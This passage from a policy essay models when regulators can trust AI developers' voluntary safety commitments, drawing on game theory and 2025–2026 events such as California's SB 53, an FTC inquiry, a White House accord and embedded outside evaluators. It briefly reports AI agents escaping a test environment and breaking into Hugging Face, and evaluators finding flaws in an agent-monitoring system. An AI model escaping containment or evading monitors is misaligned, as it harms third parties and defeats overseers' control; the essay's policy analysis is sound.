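That calculation assumes that the regulator does nothing once the promise has failed. Suppose instead that it then passes the same law, which takes effect after a share f of the period at risk has gone by. The breach now costs 100f + 20(1 − f) in harm and 20 for the law, or 40 + 80f in all. Waiting is at least as good as legislating now when

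p ≥ 8f / (1 + 8f)

| Share of the period gone before the law takes effect | Total cost if the promise is broken | Lowest p that justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 60 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 80 | 0.80 |
| 75% or more | 100 | 0.86 |

After three-quarters of the period, the law would cost at least as much as the harm it prevented, so the threshold returns to 0.86. A regulator that already has inspectors and a drafted bill can reasonably wait on a promise that a slower regulator should not trust. Being able to act quickly does not help if the harm comes all at once, as in a single catastrophic attack.

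A modest law can also make waiting the better choice by helping the regulator respond sooner. Suppose p is 0.75 and the regulator would normally need half the period to respond. Waiting then costs 42.5, more than the full law, so the regulator should legislate. But if a disclosure law costing 2 would expose breaches early enough to cut the delay to a quarter of the period, disclosure followed by waiting costs 39.5 in total, slightly less than the full law.

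The regulator's plans can affect p, because fear of a law is one reason for a developer to keep its promise. Suppose p is 0.9 while a law remains possible and 0.75 once the regulator has publicly ruled one out. For a slow regulator, the expected loss from waiting is 37 in the first case and 47.5 in the second. Publicly ruling out a law may therefore be a mistake even when waiting is the right choice.

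### Why companies act first

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models regulatory pre-emption, in which voluntary action prevents a law. (Lawyers also use "pre-emption" for a federal law that overrides state laws.) In the model, companies first choose how much to restrain themselves. Consumers then decide whether organising politically is worth the effort. If they do organise, both sides lobby over how strict the law will be.

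A simplified version with invented numbers shows the logic. Each unit of safety is worth 10 to the public and costs companies 6. A campaign would cost the public 30 and produce a law requiring 10 units, leaving the public with 70. Companies would pay 60 to comply, plus 5 for lobbying. If they volunteer 7 units instead, the public still gets 70 and has no reason to campaign, while the companies pay only 42. Nobody is worse off than under the law, because the public avoids the cost of the campaign.

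The companies volunteer because the threat is credible. They would offer nothing if campaigning cost the public more than 100, but would have to offer 9 units if it cost only 10. Maxwell and colleagues found supporting evidence in American data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases more when membership of conservation groups, which the researchers used to measure the threat, was higher. The researchers also showed that, under certain conditions, self-regulation leaves both sides better off once the costs of political influence are counted.

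AI commitments may not meet those conditions. The companies in the model act before the public decides, whereas an AI developer often only promises to act. If the public believes a promise of 8 units with probability 0.9, the promise is worth 7.2 units to it, which is enough to prevent the campaign. If the developer then breaks the promise, the public gets neither the safety nor the law. People who would have benefited from the law without paying for the campaign also lose, since they get 7 units instead of 10. These are inferences from the model, and no one appears to have estimated its quantities for AI.

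The voluntary measure itself may also raise the cost of campaigning. If mildly concerned supporters leave the campaign once companies announce something, and campaigning now costs the remaining supporters 60, the companies need to offer only 4 units. The public then ends up with 40 instead of 70.

### Experiments on support for regulation

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) tested whether supporters of regulation lose interest when companies act voluntarily. They ran experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

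The result for officials matters most here because it suggests that voluntary action can influence the people who write the rules, as well as those who lobby them. But participants in an experiment don't face angry constituents or a recent accident in the news. The programmes also concerned pollution, which regulators have decades of experience in measuring. The experiments make pre-emption plausible for AI, but they don't show how large the effect would be. They also suggest that a joint declaration by nearly all the leading developers would reduce pressure for a law more than one company's policy would.

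### The case for waiting and the case against

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that the alternative is often a bad law. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit of February 2025, Wildeford compares AI with early aviation. Airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations, and those practices later became the basis of federal rules. If a legislature requires a measure before anyone has tried it, the measure may turn out to be useless. Wildeford cites the American law on environmental review as a warning, since full reviews have sometimes taken more than four or five years and held up clean energy projects.

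Voluntary practice can also gain legal force without a new statute. A court deciding whether a company was negligent often looks at what similar companies do. Once most developers run a particular safety test, an injured person has a better case against a developer that skipped it. On this view, commitments help set the standard of care that courts will later apply to the whole industry.

Critics reply that a company can withdraw a commitment whenever it likes. Wildeford, who presents both sides, gives the example of Google, which renounced AI for weapons and surveillance in 2018 after staff protests and removed the commitment in 2025. Aviation also had decades to turn good practice into law, while AI models can go from guessing at random to outperforming people on a task in two or three years. Some AI failures might also be too large to learn from. One reader of Wildeford's essay added that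 commitments could be worse than useless if they give the public a false sense of safety, which is close to what Malhotra and colleagues found.

Both sides can agree that regulators learn something by waiting and still disagree about whether they learn enough. In the example, suppose the promise fails and the law arrives halfway through the period, but the regulator uses what it has learned to write a law that halves the remaining harm. The threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.78. If the original law had arrived a quarter of the way through instead, the threshold would have fallen to 0.67. What the regulator learns would matter more over a longer period, but with these numbers a faster response lowers the threshold more than a better law does.

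### California turns frameworks into duties

California offers the best evidence that voluntary rules can become law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

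A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. From 2027 the Office will publish annual, anonymised reports on serious safety incidents, according to DLA Piper (2025).

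Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about their frameworks. It exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

That exception matters for promises about the future because a company whose promise turns out to be time-inconsistent probably made it in good faith. The company can still violate SB 53 by ignoring its published framework, but it may amend the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore works better against developers that lie or ignore their own rules than against those that openly change their minds, although the courts may yet read it differently.

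The penalties are also small for companies of this size, at most $1 million per violation. In the running example, the developer saves $2 million by dropping its restriction. Even if the restriction were part of its framework and a fine were certain, a single fine wouldn't make it keep the promise. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million. A $10 million fine would have deterred the breach if the chance of punishment were above 20%. The same amendments added the good-faith exception and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

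The ban may also discourage useful statements. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* argues that the safest course for a company is to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. A large developer can't fully follow that advice because it must publish a framework, but it could make the framework vaguer. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than eight weeks after the law took effect. The timing is only weak evidence that the law was responsible, since the company's main stated reasons concerned measurement, politics and what one developer could achieve alone.

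### Whether voluntary commitments delayed the law

The first seven companies made their White House commitments in July 2023, and Newsom signed SB 53 twenty-six months later. Officials tried other measures in the meantime. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of models above the same computing threshold to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature had also passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size, regardless of how people used them.

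The events that followed look much like the process that supporters describe. State senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to carry out the recommendations of a working group convened by Newsom, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Companies were already publishing much of what the bill required. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that developers comply with the duty to publish transparency reports if their existing system cards disclose the required information. Anthropic endorsed the bill, though it would have preferred a federal law.

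*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the legislature weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against parts of it. Critics can point to what was left out, but the amendments alone don't show that voluntary commitments softened the law, because lobbying is a separate form of influence. That would take evidence that legislators dropped a provision because companies had already promised to do what it required.

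New York and Illinois have since enacted laws with the same main elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she said it would give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and create an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

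Voluntary commitments didn't prevent state regulation. They may have delayed it, made it easier by showing that frameworks were practical, or both. Nobody can observe what California would have passed without them, and the three state laws aren't independent evidence of the commitments' effect, because New York and Illinois could copy from California.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes legislators' choice as an "evidence dilemma", since acting early may entrench bad policy and acting late may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence while leaving most safety decisions to the companies. It corresponds to the disclosure law that costs 2 in the example. It can shorten the delay before a stronger law only if officials can check what they receive and the legislature acts on it.

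### When a broken promise is deception

American regulators can also use older laws that don't mention AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their choices.

A company that announces a safeguard it doesn't intend to build fits that test fairly well. Changing a promise after customers have relied on it is harder to classify, but privacy law has a useful precedent. Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It then rewrote its policy and rented the information to others. In 2004 the FTC charged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. Gateway settled and gave up the few thousand dollars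 it had earned from the rentals. A deployer that bought a year's access because of a promised safeguard might be in a similar position to those customers, although no AI case appears to have decided the question.

Under its general power, the FTC can normally get an order but not a fine for a first deception. It can seek fines if the company then breaks the order. This weakens the power as a deterrent, because a developer could gain from one broken promise and face heavy fines only for a second.

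On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, which it confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The subpoenas ask for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A deception case would usually start with marketing, because the agency needs to know what the companies told the public. The FTC doesn't appear to have announced any finding that either company broke the law.

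California went further on 16 November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. The complaint's heading cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

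Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up profits from the practices he challenges. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested Bonta's allegations, but the suit shows that an official may treat a company's safety assurances as claims the company must answer for, even when they aren't part of a formal commitment. The suit came four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years.

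### The White House commitment of September 2026

The federal government took a different course. On 29 September 2026, the day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House also calls an accord on "super intelligence". The wording in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* asks each company to do four things:

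- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the power to check those controls and fix faults
- have an independent outsider assess the controls
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

The commitment creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* supports it, arguing that audits might find flaws before anyone is hurt and that companies could still choose an auditor without government licensing. It adds that because the promises are public, the FTC could punish a company for breaking them.

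That last argument is plausible but may be too optimistic. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's board committees. The promise that models won't hack other systems is easier to understand and to break. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump, when asked about enforcement, named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

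The four points also do little to help the government respond sooner. The auditors report to the company's board, and the text doesn't require anyone to send their findings to officials or publish them. With Congress deadlocked and the president opposed to legislation, a federal response to a breach would probably be slow. Using the example's figures, waiting would then require a p of about 0.86.

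On 3 December the administration's AI task force followed up by meeting the signatories and setting dates. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. According to White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the second date. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but notes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The dates still make the commitment easier to assess, because outsiders can ask each company in January whether it has hired an auditor.

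### What the sequence of events can establish

Trump would probably have declined to regulate the companies even if they hadn't signed the commitment. He had dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax earlier in September, so his opposition to new rules came before the commitment. He may have sought the companies' signatures because he had already decided against a law. He did present self-policing as enough without further regulation, which is what we would expect if the commitment had pre-empted regulation.

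The FTC inquiry had been under way for months before it became public, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, so the commitment can't have caused it. News of the inquiry came one day after the signing, as Ruberry (2026) notes in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, and that timing could be misread as a sign that regulators had rejected self-policing. The commitment didn't stop the FTC from issuing subpoenas two weeks later.

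Demands for legislation also continued. By early December both Anthropic and OpenAI had published new statements on what AI regulation should look like, and Bill Gates had urged Congress to create a standalone AI regulator. In November two senators, one from each party, had asked the task force to set security standards for autonomous AI agents. The commitment itself states that its measures may eventually belong in law, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The commitment may still have reduced support for a law. The Hugging Face attack and an election that gave Democrats control of the next Congress were increasing that support, which might have grown faster without the commitment.

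### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest set of promises is even less specific. On 4 December 2026 King Charles III and several leading AI companies launched ten principles named after the Scottish house where he had gathered the industry in September. Under the principles, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and people should remain accountable for it. The Ditchley Foundation, the charity that ran the discussions, said the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

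It is unclear which companies are committed to the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), a less reliable source, reports that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them but that none has formally signed. It also reports that the principles have no enforcement or reporting requirements. A regulator could hardly assign a p to most of the principles, because they have no dates and few describe an act that a company could be shown to have skipped.

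One passage calls for governments to agree on international red lines covering biological weapons, AI that copies itself without human control, and attacks on critical systems. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify an agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. He called for global action on AI on 30 November, four days before the launch of the principles, so they don't explain his decision to seek an agreement. The principles could make governments more willing to sign it, or more willing to settle for principles instead, but any such effect won't be visible before the negotiations begin.

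## How rivals, large customers and others can undermine a commitment

A developer can revise its own promise, but other people can also make the promise too hard to keep. Judging that danger starts with listing who would gain if the commitment failed. In the running example, a deployer that has spent nothing on verification has a reason to oppose the commitment, because it loses $500,000 of business if the restriction starts and nothing if it doesn't. A deployer that has already spent $200,000 wants the restriction to start, because it can then win customers from those that aren't ready. Early spending therefore gives deployers a reason to defend the commitment.

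The table lists the main opponents in the example. The entries are inferences from what each party stands to gain.

| Who | What it gains if the restriction fails | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers that have waited | Up to $500,000 of business each | Sign up unverified customers, or move to another supplier |
| A large customer | Full access without checks | Threaten to leave, or demand an exemption |
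| Users whose work the restriction will limit | Freedom to work as before | Do the work early, or move to another supplier |
| The developer's investors | The $2 million in sales that enforcement would cost | Press managers to postpone |
| A rival developer | Less pressure to adopt the same rule | Serve unverified customers, or copy the promise and apply it loosely |

A rival may want the developer to keep its promise, because the rival gains the customers that the developer turns away while the restriction lasts. But the more customers the rival takes, the more the developer loses by keeping the promise.

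Few of these parties could break the commitment alone. A deployer that bets that the restriction will fail will lose money if the others comply, so it has to guess whether they will.

### When many deployers abandon it at once

Suppose all deployers decide at the same time whether to abandon the restriction. Let θ now stand for the strength of the commitment, meaning the share of deployers that must abandon the restriction before the developer drops it. A deployer that abandons the restriction gives up 0.4 in lost access and wasted contracts, and gains 1 if the developer drops it. Its net gain is therefore 0.6 if enough others also abandon the restriction, and otherwise it loses 0.4.

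The commitment falls if θ is zero or less, even if nobody abandons it, and survives if θ is above 1, even if everybody does. In between, when everyone knows θ exactly, either everyone abandons the commitment because they expect the others to, or nobody does, and both outcomes are stable.

Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004), in *Does One Soros Make a Difference?*, start from a model of attacks on a currency in which a little private information removes this ambiguity. Economists call such models global games. Each deployer sees θ with a small error of its own, and before seeing anything it considers every value of θ equally likely, which is what a flat prior means. The threshold then follows in four steps:

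1. Each deployer abandons the restriction if its reading of θ is below some cutoff, x\*. The commitment falls if its true strength is at or below some threshold, θ\*.
2. A deployer whose reading is exactly x\* must be indifferent. Abandoning costs 0.4 and pays 1, so this deployer must see a 40% chance that the commitment will fall.
3. The errors are symmetric and the prior is flat. So if a reading of x\* implies a 40% chance that the true strength is below θ\*, then a true strength of θ\* puts 40% of readings above x\* and 60% below it.
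4. When the strength is θ\*, 60% of deployers therefore abandon the restriction. That is just enough to bring it down, so θ\* is 0.6.

For any cost t between 0 and 1, the threshold is 1 − t. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.625. When the restriction's strength is 0.5, about 89% of deployers abandon it and it falls, although it would have survived if they had all stayed. At a strength of 0.7, only about 23% abandon it and it survives, although it would have fallen if they had all left.

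There is only one outcome because the choices of deployers with extreme readings are certain, and these determine everyone else's choices. A deployer with a very low reading abandons the restriction whatever the others do. One with a slightly higher reading knows this, so it abandons too, and the same reasoning applies to the next reading up. Deployers with very high readings always stay, and the same argument runs down from them until the two meet at the same cutoff. Rubinstein's e-mail game involves a similar chain of reasoning.

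A developer can protect its commitment by increasing the commitment's strength, θ, for example by holding enough cash to withstand losing many customers, or by making it more expensive to leave. If abandoning the restriction cost 0.7, only commitments with a strength of 0.3 or less would fall. This threshold is proved for this game. Nobody appears to have estimated the strength of any AI company's commitment, and real deployers would leave over several months while watching each other.

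### What one large customer changes

If one customer of the same total size replaced the small deployers that make up 30% of the market, the same share of the market could still defect, but all of it would leave or stay together.

Corsetti and colleagues solved this case for readings that are all very accurate. If the large customer's reading is far more accurate than anyone else's, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.72. Small deployers make up 70% of the market, and 60% of them still leave at the threshold, which contributes 0.42. The large customer adds the other 0.3. Small deployers also become bolder, and each now abandons commitments with a strength of up to about 0.72. If the large customer's reading is far less accurate than theirs, the threshold stays at 0.6, because small deployers can't count on the large customer to act when they do. Even then, a customer with more than 40% of the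 market would raise the threshold.

Its influence grows when it moves first and the others can see what it does:

| Large customer with 30% of the market | Threshold if its choice is hidden | If it visibly abandons the restriction | If it visibly stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better informed than others | 0.72 | 1 | 0 |
| Much worse informed than others | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

In the first row, small deployers ignore their own readings and copy the large customer. By leaving, the large customer can bring down any commitment that a mass departure could break, and by staying it can save any commitment that wouldn't collapse by itself. Its size has no effect on the result in this case, because the others follow it only because they think it knows something.

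In the second row, others see what the large customer chose but learn little about θ from it. A commitment with a strength of 0.5 survives only if the large customer stays, and the customer could use that power to ask for an exemption. Small deployers that hear about the exemption may decide that the restriction is weak, so the exemption could do more damage than the customer's share of sales suggests. This last step is an inference, since the model has no exemptions.

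Corsetti and colleagues found, however, that when readings are inaccurate, a large trader can make collapse more likely at some strengths and less likely at others. The evidence from real currency attacks is also mixed. A study group set up after the turmoil of 1997 and 1998 couldn't agree on whether large traders had played a pivotal role in the Asian crisis. An earlier study by the International Monetary Fund found that hedge funds had moved later than other investors.

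The large trader in the model also gains if the currency collapses. Corsetti and colleagues note that an investor with large holdings in the currency would prefer to avoid a collapse, and that the presence of such an investor would make attacks less likely. A bank that has already built a verification system is in a similar position. A developer with one large customer therefore needs to know whether that customer would gain or lose if the commitment failed. A public statement of support from that customer could help more than many private ones.

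### Manipulating what others see

So far nobody has tried to influence the readings. In Edmond (2011), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, a government that faces an uprising can make itself look stronger than it is, at a cost. Citizens know that it does this but not by how much. The same structure fits a developer that wants its commitment to look unbreakable and can choose which enforcement figures to publish or which journalists to brief. Each deployer then reads

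θ + a + its own error

where a is the developer's exaggeration. Keep the cost of abandoning at 0.4 and the standard deviation of the errors at 0.1. Suppose that exaggerating by 0.1 costs the developer as much as losing a tenth of its deployers. Edmond's equations then put the threshold at about 0.30, half its previous level. Every developer with a true strength between 0.30 and 0.55 makes itself look like a 0.55, and only about 5% of deployers leave.

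Deployers can't subtract a fixed amount for exaggeration, because the amount varies. A developer at 0.30 adds 0.25, while one at 0.50 adds 0.05. Deployers also can't pool their readings. Edmond shows that if each further exaggeration takes more resources than the last, citizens with very accurate information who acted as a single decision-maker would not be misled at all.

More information can make this worse. If the errors shrink to 0.05, the threshold falls from 0.30 to about 0.18, because more deployers have readings close to the inflated average. If exaggeration becomes twice as hard instead, the threshold rises to about 0.46. Edmond calls the first change an increase in the quantity of information and the second an increase in its reliability. He proves that, in this version of the model, a given percentage change in reliability has exactly twice the effect of the same change in quantity,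 in the opposite direction. For AI, this suggests that ten more articles based on a developer's own figures could help a weak commitment stay credible, while one independent check could show that it is weak.

When readings are very inaccurate and each further exaggeration hurts the government more than the last, the mere possibility of exaggeration can also make people so suspicious that the government would do better if it could promise not to exaggerate.

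Opponents can spread doubt in the same way, by telling reporters that the developer is about to give in. Edmond contrasts his model with one by Bueno de Mesquita in which dissidents try to make the government look vulnerable. Because the dissidents don't know how strong the government is, they all choose the same level of effort, which citizens can anticipate. By analogy, deployers can discount a rival's predictions of failure if the rival knows no more than they do. They would find it harder to discount predictions from a large customer that has spent months negotiating with the developer.

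When there are only a few players, each one's ordinary business decisions also affect what the others believe. The deployers in Angeletos and Lian's model are too small for this to matter. Babichenko (2026), in *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others*, developed a way to solve games in which it does. In his main example, one player pushes a shared quantity towards +1 and the other pushes it towards −1, and each sees the quantity only through private noise. Each push therefore also changes what the other player infers. Babichenko calls the value of changing the other player's beliefs the information wedge. Because of it, both players act differently than they would if their actions couldn't affect each other's information.

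A large customer that signs a small contract with a rival supplier may want the rival's model, but it may also want the developer to think it is ready to leave. The developer might turn away a minor customer partly to look firm. Each gives up money to influence what the other believes. In Babichenko's computed example, pooling the two players' signals leaves both better off, and the gain is about ten times larger when their aims conflict than when they agree. Most of the gain comes from ending the attempts to manipulate rather than from better estimates. This suggests that a shared record of who has passed verification would be most valuable where trust is lowest. But the finding comes from calculations with chosen parameters, and two players trying to influence one number is very different from a contract negotiation.

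### Why rivals undercut each other

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models two developers racing for a prize. In each round, each developer either takes safety precautions, which cost 1, or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. The two split a market worth 4 a round in proportion to their speed. The race lasts about 100 rounds, and the winner gets 10,000, which the two share if they finish together. A developer that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

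Suppose the chance of disaster is 60%. The average payoffs per round are then:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Each developer does better by skipping precautions whatever the other does, so both end up with 31 instead of the 51 they would get if both took them. With these speeds, this conflict between individual and joint interests arises when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range safe conduct spreads without help, and below it both developers earn more by taking the risk. Han and colleagues report that the range in which safety spreads without help disappears as the number of racers grows, which is a bad sign for an industry with many competitors.

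In the model, developers can commit to safety before each race, but a commitment takes effect only if both agree to it. A developer that refuses can skip precautions without punishment, while one that agrees and then skips them loses speed. In one version, the other developer imposes this punishment and also loses some speed. In the other version, an outside institution imposes it.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing well. In the lower part of the conflict range, the most successful strategy was to offer a commitment, keep it if the other side agreed, punish cheating, and skip precautions if the other side refused. This works because a developer that refuses faces an unsafe rival and scores 31, while two that commit score 51 each. A cheat would score 61 if nobody punished it. Some cheats survived when punishing them greatly reduced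 the punisher's own score.

Punishing everyone who skipped precautions, whether or not they had promised anything, did worse. It discouraged risks that were worth taking when disasters were unlikely, and left too much unsafe development in the middle range when punishment required a large sacrifice. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary commitments can do better than blanket rules, but their model supports this only for commitments that carry real penalties when broken.

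The model also includes only the developers' gains and losses. At a 30% chance of disaster, two unsafe developers average about 54 a round and two safe ones 51, so the gamble counts as socially desirable in the model. If each disaster also did the public harm equivalent to 10 a round, the safe outcome would be slightly better. The harm to others would be much larger for the dangers that most safety frameworks address, such as biological weapons, so the case against blanket rules would be weaker.

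### The matching pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman, chief executive of its rival OpenAI, pledged the same day that OpenAI would do likewise. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Amodei's call for "employee-like access" for teams that would check whether companies follow their safety practices and commitments.

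A matching pledge removes one reason to break a promise, because neither company has to fear bearing the burden alone. But it doesn't supply the penalty that the race model requires. Neither pledge set a consequence for a company that delivered less than the other.

Anthropic was the first to deliver on its commitment. It initially named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties. On 15 October Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR, a non-profit evaluator. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR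 employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. It is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in that tier. The term "embedded evaluator" can therefore mean very different things even within one company.

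OpenAI took longer. It had already let METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each send one researcher for a pilot between 21 July and 11 August, but this was before the pledge, so it can't count as keeping it. The researchers found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public received a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

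In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were actually dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which appears to reprint a CNBC report. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, outside evaluators' access to staff is less useful than the written terms suggest.

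On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

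In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of 29 September and didn't mention Altman's earlier promise. This is consistent with OpenAI replacing a stronger promise with a weaker one, but the agreements may also be a first phase that it means to extend, as thezvi hopes.

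Two months after the pledges, both companies had outsiders at work, which is more than most voluntary commitments have achieved so quickly. But Anthropic gave METR broader access than the other company gave its outsiders, and this difference shows how a rival can undermine a commitment while appearing to match it. If customers and officials treat the two arrangements as equivalent, Anthropic gets little credit for the broader access and has less reason to keep providing it. This is a prediction from the race model, and Anthropic has given no sign of retreating.

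Embedded evaluators also can't impose consequences on a company beyond bad publicity. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a test of accountability with three requirements: outsiders can observe what a company does, a competent body can require it to justify its conduct, and that body can impose consequences. Embedded evaluators help greatly with the first and somewhat with the second. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

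OpenAI has backed one possible remedy, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. Supporting a law that would bind both a company and its rivals is better evidence of the company's intentions than only matching a pledge, although supporting a bill that may never pass commits the company to little.

### Rushing to act before the restriction starts

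Announcing a restriction in advance gives people time to do more of the restricted activity before it takes effect. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn described this risk in 2008 as the "green paradox". If the owners of oil and coal expect climate policy to become stricter, they have a reason to extract and sell more now, so a policy meant to reduce emissions may cause them to happen sooner. Sinn's argument is theoretical, and the strength of the effect depends on how easily owners can change when they sell.

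In the running example, suppose a security company plans 25 network tests each quarter. Verification will add $2,000 to the cost of each test once the restriction starts, and bringing a test forward by a quarter costs $500 in overtime. The company saves money by moving the first 25 affected tests forward if

2,000p > 500

so it does this if p is above 0.25. The number of unverified tests doubles in the last quarter before the restriction. At p = 1 the company would also bring forward tests planned for the following two quarters if it had enough staff.

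A deployer, by contrast, builds a verification system only if p is above 0.4. When p is between 0.25 and 0.4, the announcement leads people to rush unverified work without adding safeguards. The figures are invented, but a promise could easily be credible enough to make people hurry but not to make them prepare, because hurrying usually takes fewer resources than preparing.

People can only rush work that can be done early. A company can test a network ahead of time, but it can't do next year's daily monitoring today. It can also download an open-weight model before the developer stops offering it, and keep the copy.

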